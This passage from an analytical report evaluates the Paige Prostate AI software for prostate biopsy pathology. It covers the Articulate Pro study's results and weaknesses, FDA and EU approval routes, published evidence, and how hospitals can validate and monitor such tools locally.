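Pathologists requested IHC less often at all three sites, and each fall was statistically significant. The abstract reports odds ratios of 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33. These compare odds, not percentages, so 0.50 doesn't mean half as many requests.

The odds are the number of cases with IHC divided by the number without. At site A, the odds fell from 0.64 at baseline (118 ÷ 185) to 0.32 in phase 4 (81 ÷ 255), giving an odds ratio of 0.50. But the share of cases with IHC fell from 38.9% to 24.1%, a reduction of 38%. The two measures are almost the same when an event is rare, but the odds ratio makes the change look bigger when the event happens in about a quarter of cases or more, as here.

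| | Baseline | Concurrent read | Odds ratio | Relative reduction in cases with IHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 118 of 303 (38.9%) | 81 of 336 (24.1%) | 0.50 | 38% |
| Site B | 35 of 136 (25.7%) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 0.43 | 46% |
| Site C | 50 of 125 (40.0%) | 23 of 111 (20.7%) | 0.33 | 48% |

The published odds ratios also adjust for diagnosis, because ASAP cases are much more likely to need IHC. Without that adjustment, they would be 0.50, 0.47 and 0.39. In their discussion, Browning and colleagues describe the reduction as between a third and a half, which matches the raw figures. Across the three sites, IHC use fell from 36% of cases to 21%, so about 15 in 100 patients avoided it.

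The reduction in IHC use is the study's most convincing result. It occurred at all three hospitals despite their different habits, and the Porto timing experiment and the Utrecht trial also found less IHC with Paige Prostate. A new ordering rule probably explained most of the reduction in Utrecht. Browning and colleagues report no major changes to pathology processes between the two phases, so a similar explanation is less likely here.

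This result is not quite secure, though. Pathologists knew that the researchers were counting their requests, and habits can change over two years. At the end of the study, only one of eight pathologists agreed that the software might reduce IHC requests and six were neutral, but they may not have noticed a change in their own behaviour. Fewer stains are an improvement only if the diagnoses were still right, and nobody checked this independently in phase 4.

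### Objections to the design and the researchers' replies

Articulate Pro did not randomise patients, and every baseline case came before every phase 4 case at the same site. Browning and colleagues defend the design as a practical way to observe software in ordinary work. They treat the groups as equivalent because the mix of diagnoses and grades did not differ significantly between the phases, but a real difference can fall short of significance. Pathologists diagnosed cancer in 71.6% of baseline cases and 74.7% of phase 4 cases. Chance could easily account for that gap, but the groups are too small to rule out a change of several percentage points in either direction.

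The lack of an independent reference diagnosis is a more serious weakness. No expert panel re-read the cases blinded to the software's output, and the final report, which served as the correct answer, had already been influenced by the software. The second pathologist in phase 3 could also see the first pathologist's opinion and the software's output. Browning and colleagues reply that a panel would have delayed patients' reports, and that pathologists who ask a colleague for help normally explain what they are unsure about.

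Both points describe clinical work fairly, but a panel could have re-read the stored slides months later without delaying any reports. Without a panel, the study shows that reports changed but not whether they became more accurate. The abstract's claim that AI can "enhance diagnostic accuracy" therefore needs other evidence, such as the reader studies.

The same gap limits the study's evidence on safety. Browning and colleagues conclude that hospitals can introduce the software safely if they train pathologists, monitor the system and audit the results. In phase 4, which came closest to how a hospital would use the software, pathologists called only 126 cases benign. Even if experts had re-read all of them and found no missed cancer, the true miss rate could still have been up to about 3%. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically record technical failures, though they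 say the system was available nearly all the time.

All 11 pathologists were urological specialists, and Browning and colleagues describe them as a self-selected group with an interest in AI. They argue that their results are therefore conservative, because non-specialists report most prostate biopsies in Britain and have more to gain from AI. The reader study by Raciti and colleagues offers some support for this on detection, since generalists' sensitivity improved more than that of the two specialists.

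It's less clear that the argument extends to speed, and only a study in smaller hospitals could settle this. Site A's result came from a teaching hospital with a mature digital system and a local IT team to connect the software to it. Pathologists at a smaller hospital might need more help, but the hospital might lack the equipment that made the software quick to use at Site A. Less confident pathologists might also order more stains in response to false flags.

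The loss of the second-read phase at site C matters for a similar reason. The results on changed diagnoses come only from the two busier sites. Site C handles the fewest prostate biopsies, about 400 a year, and its staff had little previous experience of reporting with AI. It could not manage the adjudication, which is useful to know for a hospital thinking of copying phase 3.

### Paige's part in the study

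According to the accepted manuscript of Browning and colleagues, co-author Margaret Horton of Paige worked on the study design, the funding bid, the text, and the figures and tables, and Juan Retamero, the other co-author from Paige, helped draft the manuscript. The study's public registration, ISRCTN's *Driving improvements for prostate biopsy patients using Paige Prostate AI software*, lists Horton as a scientific contact with a Paige email address.

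Paige took no part in the analysis, which an Oxford statistician led, and this protects the calculations. It doesn't remove the company's influence on what the researchers measured or how the paper presents the results. The abstract, for instance, gives the 30-hour fall at one site but not the result at the other two.

According to the paper, Paige sought no specific commercial benefit from the results. Paige's owner, Tempus, has since cited them in NICE's *Consultation comments on the draft remit and draft scope* (2026). It proposes giving evidence from Articulate Pro and similar studies more weight than retrospective tests, and says the study showed that Paige Prostate can shorten waiting times. Giving such studies more weight makes sense for effects on workflow, which tests on stored slides can't measure, but a retrospective test with an expert panel may be better evidence of accuracy.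 The study measured only the laboratory's part of the wait, and the evidence of a reduction comes from one site.

### From one site to the whole country

The press accounts differ mostly in how they describe the result at that one site. ReachMD's *Articulate Pro Study Evaluates Ai Assistance For Prostate Biopsy Reporting* (2026) accurately reports shorter turnaround "at one site" and less IHC at all three. CLP Magazine, a trade publication for laboratories, reports that the software cut turnaround "by nearly a day in UK NHS pathology labs".

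The paper gives no combined figure for the three hospitals. Weighting each site's change by its number of phase 4 cases gives an average reduction of about 20 hours, which would fit "nearly a day". Weighting by the number of prostate biopsies each hospital reports in a year gives only 13 hours, because site B, where turnaround did not fall, is the busiest.

MedTech Spectrum's *Tempus Highlights AI's Role in Improving Prostate Biopsy Reporting Accuracy* repeats the company's claim that the software "improves diagnostic consistency" and "accelerates turnaround times". The published results do not compare how consistently pathologists diagnosed with and without the software. Sandle (2026), in *AI helps pathologists spot prostate cancer faster*, presents the result as pathologists spotting cancer faster, but turnaround time measures when the pathologist signs the report.

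The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) leads with safety. It quotes Clare Verrill, who led the study, calling the results "vital evidence" that the NHS can roll out the technology safely and effectively. Pathology in Practice published an article with the same headline and quotation. Neither the headline nor the quotation includes the paper's conditions about training, monitoring and audit.

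British hospitals perform between 70,000 and 100,000 prostate biopsies a year. Browning and colleagues apply their 5.4% to these and estimate that the software could lead to "optimised diagnostic reports" for 3,000 to 5,000 patients annually. This estimate assumes that every change was an improvement, and it includes grade changes that would have made no difference to treatment. Applying the 1.3% instead gives 900 to 1,300 patients, or 300 to 3,000 when the confidence interval is taken into account.

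They also estimate that cutting turnaround by a day could save patients 100,000 days of waiting, using the upper figure for the number of biopsies and assuming that every hospital would improve almost as much as site A. With the 13-hour average, the saving would be about 54,000 days, and even that figure is based on two changes that were not statistically significant.

A hospital could not assume it would get both benefits, because they came from different phases of the study. The changed reports came from phase 3, in which pathologists had to adjudicate 37% of cases. Across Britain, that would mean roughly 26,000 to 37,000 extra stains or second opinions a year. The time savings came from phase 4, which had no compulsory adjudication, and the researchers did not analyse turnaround in phase 3. A hospital that did not require adjudication might catch fewer disagreements, but requiring it might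 delay reports.

### Costs and pathologists' views

Browning and colleagues say the savings in stains and time imply "a strong rationale for deployment", but their paper includes no costs. The York Health Economics Consortium has carried out a cost-effectiveness analysis for a separate paper. It has listed *Can a Diagnostic AI Tool to Read Prostate Cancer Biopsies* (2025), whose title suggests it reports the same analysis, but the listing contains no figures and the full paper does not seem to have appeared.

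NICE has commissioned its own assessment of eight prostate tools, including Paige Prostate. The protocol, *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (Brazzelli and Boyers, 2026), describes plans to model the costs of false positives and overtreatment as well as any savings. Those costs could matter here, since the only extra cancer in phase 3 was a tiny Grade Group 1 tumour.

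The full survey of pathologists is also due in a separate paper. According to the summary available so far, eight of the 11 pathologists responded at the end of the study. All eight would use the software if they had it, seven of them for every case, and six thought it could save time. But two did not find the software's Gleason output easy to interpret, and three were concerned that it might influence their own grades. At least two of the three hospitals have decided to keep using the software routinely, and the third is considering it.

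## Approval, published evidence and local checks

The three Articulate Pro hospitals used the same software and got different results, so a hospital thinking of buying a tool can't assume its own results will match any of theirs. Regulatory approval and published studies can narrow the choice, but the hospital still has to test the software on its own slides.

### The US route to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in class III, the highest-risk class, but its maker can ask the agency to move it down through a process called De Novo. Paige made this request for Paige Prostate, and the FDA granted it in September 2021. The decision allowed Paige to sell the software and created a class II category for software that helps pathologists read slides.

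eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, the online text of the regulation, sets conditions called special controls for every product in this category. The label must name the type of specimen, the scanner and the intended users, and describe when the software may fail. The maker must test the software alone on slides it did not use for training, check that repeated scans give consistent results, and compare pathologists' diagnoses with and without the software.

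On the six-level scale of efficacy, that takes a product up to level 3. The special controls don't require a study on current patients, a measurement of turnaround time or proof that patients do better. The FDA expected Paige Prostate to help "a small proportion of men" get a correct diagnosis and to save pathologists a limited amount of time, according to the decision summary hosted by Innolitics.

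In the repeat-scan test in the same file, three operators each used a different machine to scan the same 35 slides with cancer and 36 without. The software flagged all the cancer slides every time. It also wrongly flagged six benign slides at least once, but none on all three scans. The tissue was identical each time, so small differences between scans must have pushed those slides over the software's threshold.

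Later products can take a route called 510(k), as the FDA explained when it announced the 2021 decision. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Ibex named Paige Prostate as the predicate for its own prostate tool, which the FDA cleared in January 2025.

The FDA's published summary compares the two products feature by feature. Both analyse the same kind of slide from the same model of scanner, and both direct the pathologist to a suspicious area after a first diagnosis. Ibex's tool checks only cases that a pathologist has called benign, and displays a heat map instead of a single point. Ibex argued that these differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA agreed that the products were equivalent.

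"Equivalent" does not mean equally accurate, and the summary reports no test of the two products on the same slides. To meet the special controls, Ibex ran its own reader study, in which pathologists' specificity fell, although it had not fallen in Paige's study. Ibex wrote in the summary that laboratories could manage the lower specificity with measures such as extra stains, and the FDA cleared the product.

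Few products have taken either route. Innolitics' *QPN · Software Algorithm Device To Assist Users In Digital Pathology* listed only these two in the category in June 2026. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* describes two more De Novo decisions on slide-reading software, but one product predicts how an already diagnosed prostate cancer will progress, and the other screens cervical cell samples. When a pathology tool is described as "FDA-approved", hospitals should therefore ask what the FDA approved it to do.

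### What a European CE mark means

In the European Union, a product needs a CE mark, which its maker applies after establishing that the product meets EU law. Under the old directive on diagnostic tests, detection software usually fell into the lowest-risk group, and makers could certify it themselves. The much stricter In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which has applied since May 2022, places most of this software in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. An outside organisation called a notified body must then review the evidence before the maker can apply the mark. Like the US rules, the IVDR requires evidence that the product performs well, but not proof that patients do better.

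Products already on the market have extra time to comply. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) gives May 2026 as the deadline for class C, but an EU amendment adopted in 2024 moved it to the end of 2028. To qualify, a maker must have certified the product under the old directive before the IVDR took effect, applied to a notified body by May 2026 and signed an agreement with one by September 2026.

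In late 2026, a hospital may therefore be choosing between two CE-marked tools, one that a notified body has reviewed and one that only its maker has assessed. The self-certified tool may also be an older version, because makers lose the extra time if they significantly change a product's design or purpose.

Great Britain still uses rules based on the old directive. According to Matthews and colleagues, products with a CE mark under that directive can stay on sale there until as late as June 2030, subject to conditions.

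### What buyers can find in public

A US buyer can read the FDA's summaries, which contain many of the less favourable figures for the Paige and Ibex products. In 2023, Matthews and colleagues searched company websites, conference lists, official databases and scientific papers to see what a European or British buyer could find about AI products that analyse slides prepared with the standard stain.

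In one count, 26 products from 15 companies had approval for sale. The makers had certified 24 of these themselves, and only two had approval under the IVDR. Fraunhofer's *Digital Pathology AI Companies* gives a higher number of IVDR-approved products for January 2024, in the low double digits, possibly because it counts a wider range of software.

Only 11 of the 26 products (42%) had a peer-reviewed study that tested them on slides from a hospital that had not supplied training data. This standard is easy to meet, since a test of the software alone on stored slides would count. Of the 15 products with any publication, seven went on sale before their first publication. Four of the 23 publications were independent, which Matthews and colleagues defined as having no company funding and no authors who worked for the company or owned shares in it.

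The lack of published studies doesn't prove that the other products work badly. Their makers may have good unpublished evidence, but a buyer would have to ask for it and judge it without peer review.

Matthews and Treanor (2026) have since updated the survey and widened it to other stains, bringing the total to 90 products. Of the 33 that use the standard stain, 17 (52%) had a published external test. This may not be a rise from the earlier 42%, which counted only peer-reviewed papers. With preprints included, the earlier figure was 54%. Only four of the 33 had published results on British slides. The researchers keep a public register of products and studies, which is a sensible place for a buyer to start.

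British buyers considering Paige Prostate can also consult NICE's *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* (2021), a briefing to help hospitals make their own decisions rather than a recommendation to use the software. It covers five observational studies, which NICE rated as low to moderate in quality. None took place in Britain, and NICE found no published prospective study showing better patient outcomes.

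The total number of slides is 3,444 in the briefing's summary but 2,844 in its main text. The difference is 600, the number of biopsies NICE gives for the Brazilian study by da Silva and colleagues. That study appears twice among the five, as a conference abstract and as a full paper, so the summary's total probably includes its biopsies twice. If so, there were four studies and about 2,800 slides.

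NICE also gives a price, which is rare in this literature. Paige charged from £1 a slide, plus a one-off fee, typically from £15,000, to connect the software to the laboratory's computer system. At nine slides a case, a hospital with 1,000 cases a year would pay about £9,000 a year after the initial fee. NICE's newer assessment of eight prostate tools, described in the previous section, should be more useful to buyers because it will compare products and model their costs.

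### Why evidence belongs to a version and a way of use

The name "Paige Prostate" covers several different things. NICE's briefing includes studies of an "Alpha" version and of version 1.0. The FDA authorised version 2.1.501 and required Paige to keep it locked, meaning that the software does not go on learning from new cases. The English hospitals used a product with more functions, and in a different way:

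| | Authorised by the FDA in 2021 | Used in the English hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| What the pathologist sees | One point on each suspicious slide | Overlays on suspicious areas |
| Grading | None | Gleason patterns and Grade Group |
| When the pathologist sees it | After making a diagnosis | After the diagnosis in phase 3, at any time in phase 4 |

The FDA's reader study therefore can't establish that concurrent reading is safe or that the software's grades are right. The fall in IHC requests in England came from concurrent reading, so a US hospital that uses the software only as a second read may not get the same reduction. If a pathologist orders stains before finishing the first diagnosis, the software's output comes too late to prevent them.

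Matthews and colleagues could not always tell whether a published study had tested the version on sale. Newer versions are often better, but a change that improves average performance can make the software worse on a particular scanner or type of tumour. Buyers should ask the maker which version each study tested and for a list of later changes.

Approval can also differ between modules that appear on the same screen. Paige warns on its website that if a laboratory combines an approved product with one sold for research only, the whole workflow counts as research and the laboratory can't use it for diagnosis.

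The FDA can also limit its authorisation to a particular scanner. Paige trained its software on images from a Leica scanner, but the tests for the FDA used a Philips model, and the FDA authorised the software only for that model. Ibex's US clearance has the same restriction.

### Checking the software before use

The Digital Pathology Association's *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a laboratory first check its scanner and then check the AI software on images from that scanner. The association's working group included people from industry. The two checks are separate because a scan can be clear enough for a pathologist and still cause the software to make errors. Many hospitals skip the second check, according to *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton,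 2026).

The College of American Pathologists recommends that a laboratory introducing digital pathology test the system on at least 60 cases and reach more than 95% agreement between readings on glass and on screen. This tests whether pathologists can diagnose from the scans, but it doesn't measure how well the AI performs.

If the maker tested the software on one scanner and the hospital owns another, Silberman and colleagues accept a simpler validation in which the laboratory scans the same slides on both machines and compares the software's results, treating those from the original scanner as correct. They suggest matching results on at least 95% of slides, or a kappa above 0.8, as examples of good agreement.

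Software can reach 95% agreement and still miss many cancers. Suppose a hospital scans 200 slides, and on the original scanner the software flags the 20 with cancer and no others. On the new scanner it misses ten of those cancers, and its other results are unchanged. The results still agree on 190 of 200 slides, or 95%, even though the software now misses half the cancers. Kappa would be about 0.64, so the software would pass the percentage agreement test but fail the kappa test. A hospital should count agreement on cancer slides separately.

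A local check also needs slides that reflect the hospital's own stains and mix of patients. The College of American Pathologists told the US Congress that AI performance depends on the characteristics of local data (CAP Today, 2026). Consecutive cases are the best starting point because they include the faded stains, folded tissue and benign tissue resembling cancer that occur in practice. The laboratory should count unreadable scans in the results, since at Yale these contained more cancers than the software missed on readable ones.

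Someone also has to decide the correct answer for each slide. Silberman and colleagues recommend at least three pathologists for a maker's study but accept one for a local check, because few laboratories can spare three. A laboratory that uses one pathologist should at least get a second opinion on the slides where the pathologist and the tool disagree, and on a random sample of those where they agree, to avoid the one-sided re-reading described earlier.

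The hospital should write down its pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the software achieves, especially after paying to install it. The pass mark should cover missed cancers, false flags per case and scans that the software fails to process. There is no agreed standard to copy. *The critical role of standards for AI in digital pathology* (Chauhan, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of coordinated and adopted standards across the field.

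The next step is a silent run on incoming cases, with the output hidden from pathologists. This can reveal slow processing, files that won't open and too many false flags before these problems affect patients. Yousef and colleagues recommend a pilot with real users next, to measure the effect on workload and decisions. They describe their step-by-step framework as practical advice that nobody has formally validated.

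### How little a perfect score can prove

Suppose the software finds all 100 cancers in a local check. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^100. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The software could therefore miss 3% of cancers and still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. For other numbers of cancers, dividing 3 by the number gives nearly the same miss rate as the full formula, unless the number is very small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

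| Cancers tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A hospital can collect 100 prostate cancers fairly quickly. About 72% of the baseline cases in Articulate Pro had cancer, so 100 cancers would take about 140 consecutive biopsies, or four months' work at Site C. But most of those cancers would be easy to see, and many would appear on several slides. If only ten were single tiny tumours of the kind a pathologist might overlook, a tool that found all ten could still have a miss rate of 26% for that kind of tumour.

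Local testing is even harder for lymph nodes. In CONFIDENT-B, 24 of the 190 specimens had micrometastases. At that rate, a hospital would need about 790 specimens to test the software on 100 specimens with micrometastases, and Utrecht would take almost three years to collect that many.

The same problem affects groups of patients. In the FDA's standalone test of Paige Prostate, 26 of the 311 slides with cancer came from Black or African American men. Even if the software had found all 26, its true miss rate in this group could still be as high as 11%. NICE notes that men with an African or African-Caribbean family background have a higher risk of prostate cancer. It also reports that Paige has unpublished data showing no difference in performance between ethnic groups. A hospital with many Black patients has good reason to ask for those data.

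Small samples also make it hard to choose a fair pass mark. Suppose a hospital tests 100 cancers and accepts up to two misses. Software with a true miss rate of 5% would still pass about 12% of the time, and software with a true miss rate of 2% would fail about 32% of the time. If the hospital accepted no misses, software with a true miss rate of only 1% would fail about 63% of the time.

Hospitals with the same scanner and software version can get round this by pooling their results. A hospital can also add difficult slides from its archive, as long as it reports them separately from the consecutive cases. Even then, a local check is much better at detecting a serious fault, such as software that misses a fifth of cancers on the hospital's scanner, than at confirming a miss rate below 1%.

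### Monitoring after the software goes live

A locked version doesn't change, but its results can still shift with a new batch of stain, a repaired scanner or a different mix of patients. This is known as drift. Silberman and colleagues recommend regular quality control, for example by running control slides through the whole process. If the laboratory rescans the same slides every week, any change in the output must come from the scanner or the software. To test the staining as well, staff have to cut and stain fresh sections.

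Neither of the two US products displays a score for a slide it does not flag, so the score of a cancer control slide could drift towards the threshold without anyone noticing until the flag disappears. Including a few control slides with small or faint cancers would give an earlier warning. A benign slide whose result changes once is less worrying, given how often that happened in Paige's own repeat-scan test.

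The share of benign cases that the software flags is also easy to track, but it is noisy. If the software normally flags 25% of benign cases and the laboratory reports 100 such cases a month, chance alone will move the monthly figure between about 17% and 33%. A rise to 30% in one month means very little, but the same rise sustained for a year would probably be real.

Overrides, in which a pathologist rejects the software's result, need more interpretation. A pathologist who rejects every flag gains nothing from the software, while accepting every flag may be a sign of relying on it too much, as some readers did in the experiments described earlier. Silberman and colleagues warn that a tool meant as a second read could in effect become the first. If overrides become rarer over time, the pathologists may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking its results.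 The laboratory would have to review whether the accepted flags were correct to find out which.

Override records don't show cancers that both the pathologist and the software missed. To find those, the laboratory has to re-read a random sample of cases that the pathologist called benign and the software didn't flag. By the rule of three, if it re-reads 100 and finds no cancer, up to 3% of such cases could still contain one. The laboratory can also check the earlier biopsies of men later diagnosed with cancer, though that may take years.

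When the maker releases an update, the laboratory should run its original test slides through the new version and compare the results slide by slide, because two versions can have the same overall sensitivity but miss different cancers. The US special controls require makers to plan how they will manage the software after installation, and the FDA's letter to Ibex refers the company to guidance on which changes need a new clearance, but hospitals still need to test the software on their own scanners.

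Pathologists also need to know when the software has not analysed a slide. Ibex's tool measures how much tissue is on the slide and how much of it is out of focus, and gives no cancer score if either is outside the accepted range. During an outage, no slide gets a score. In both cases the slide has no flag, and a busy pathologist could take that to mean the software found no cancer. The laboratory therefore needs a clear "not analysed" label, a log of failures and a rule for whether reports wait until the system is working again. Articulate Pro did not record technical failures systematically, so it provides little evidence of how often this would be a problem.

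CorePlus in Puerto Rico has published this kind of monitoring data. The fall in revised diagnoses described earlier could be a good or bad sign, and the laboratory can't tell which without systematically re-reading benign cases that had no alert.

In the US, manufacturers must report adverse events involving their devices to the FDA, but this system may pick up few cancer-detection errors. A missed cancer may come to light only years later, and because a pathologist signed the report, the error may not be linked to the software. Unless the hospital has kept the software's output and version number with each case, nobody will be able to tell whether the software also missed the cancer or the pathologist dismissed its flag.
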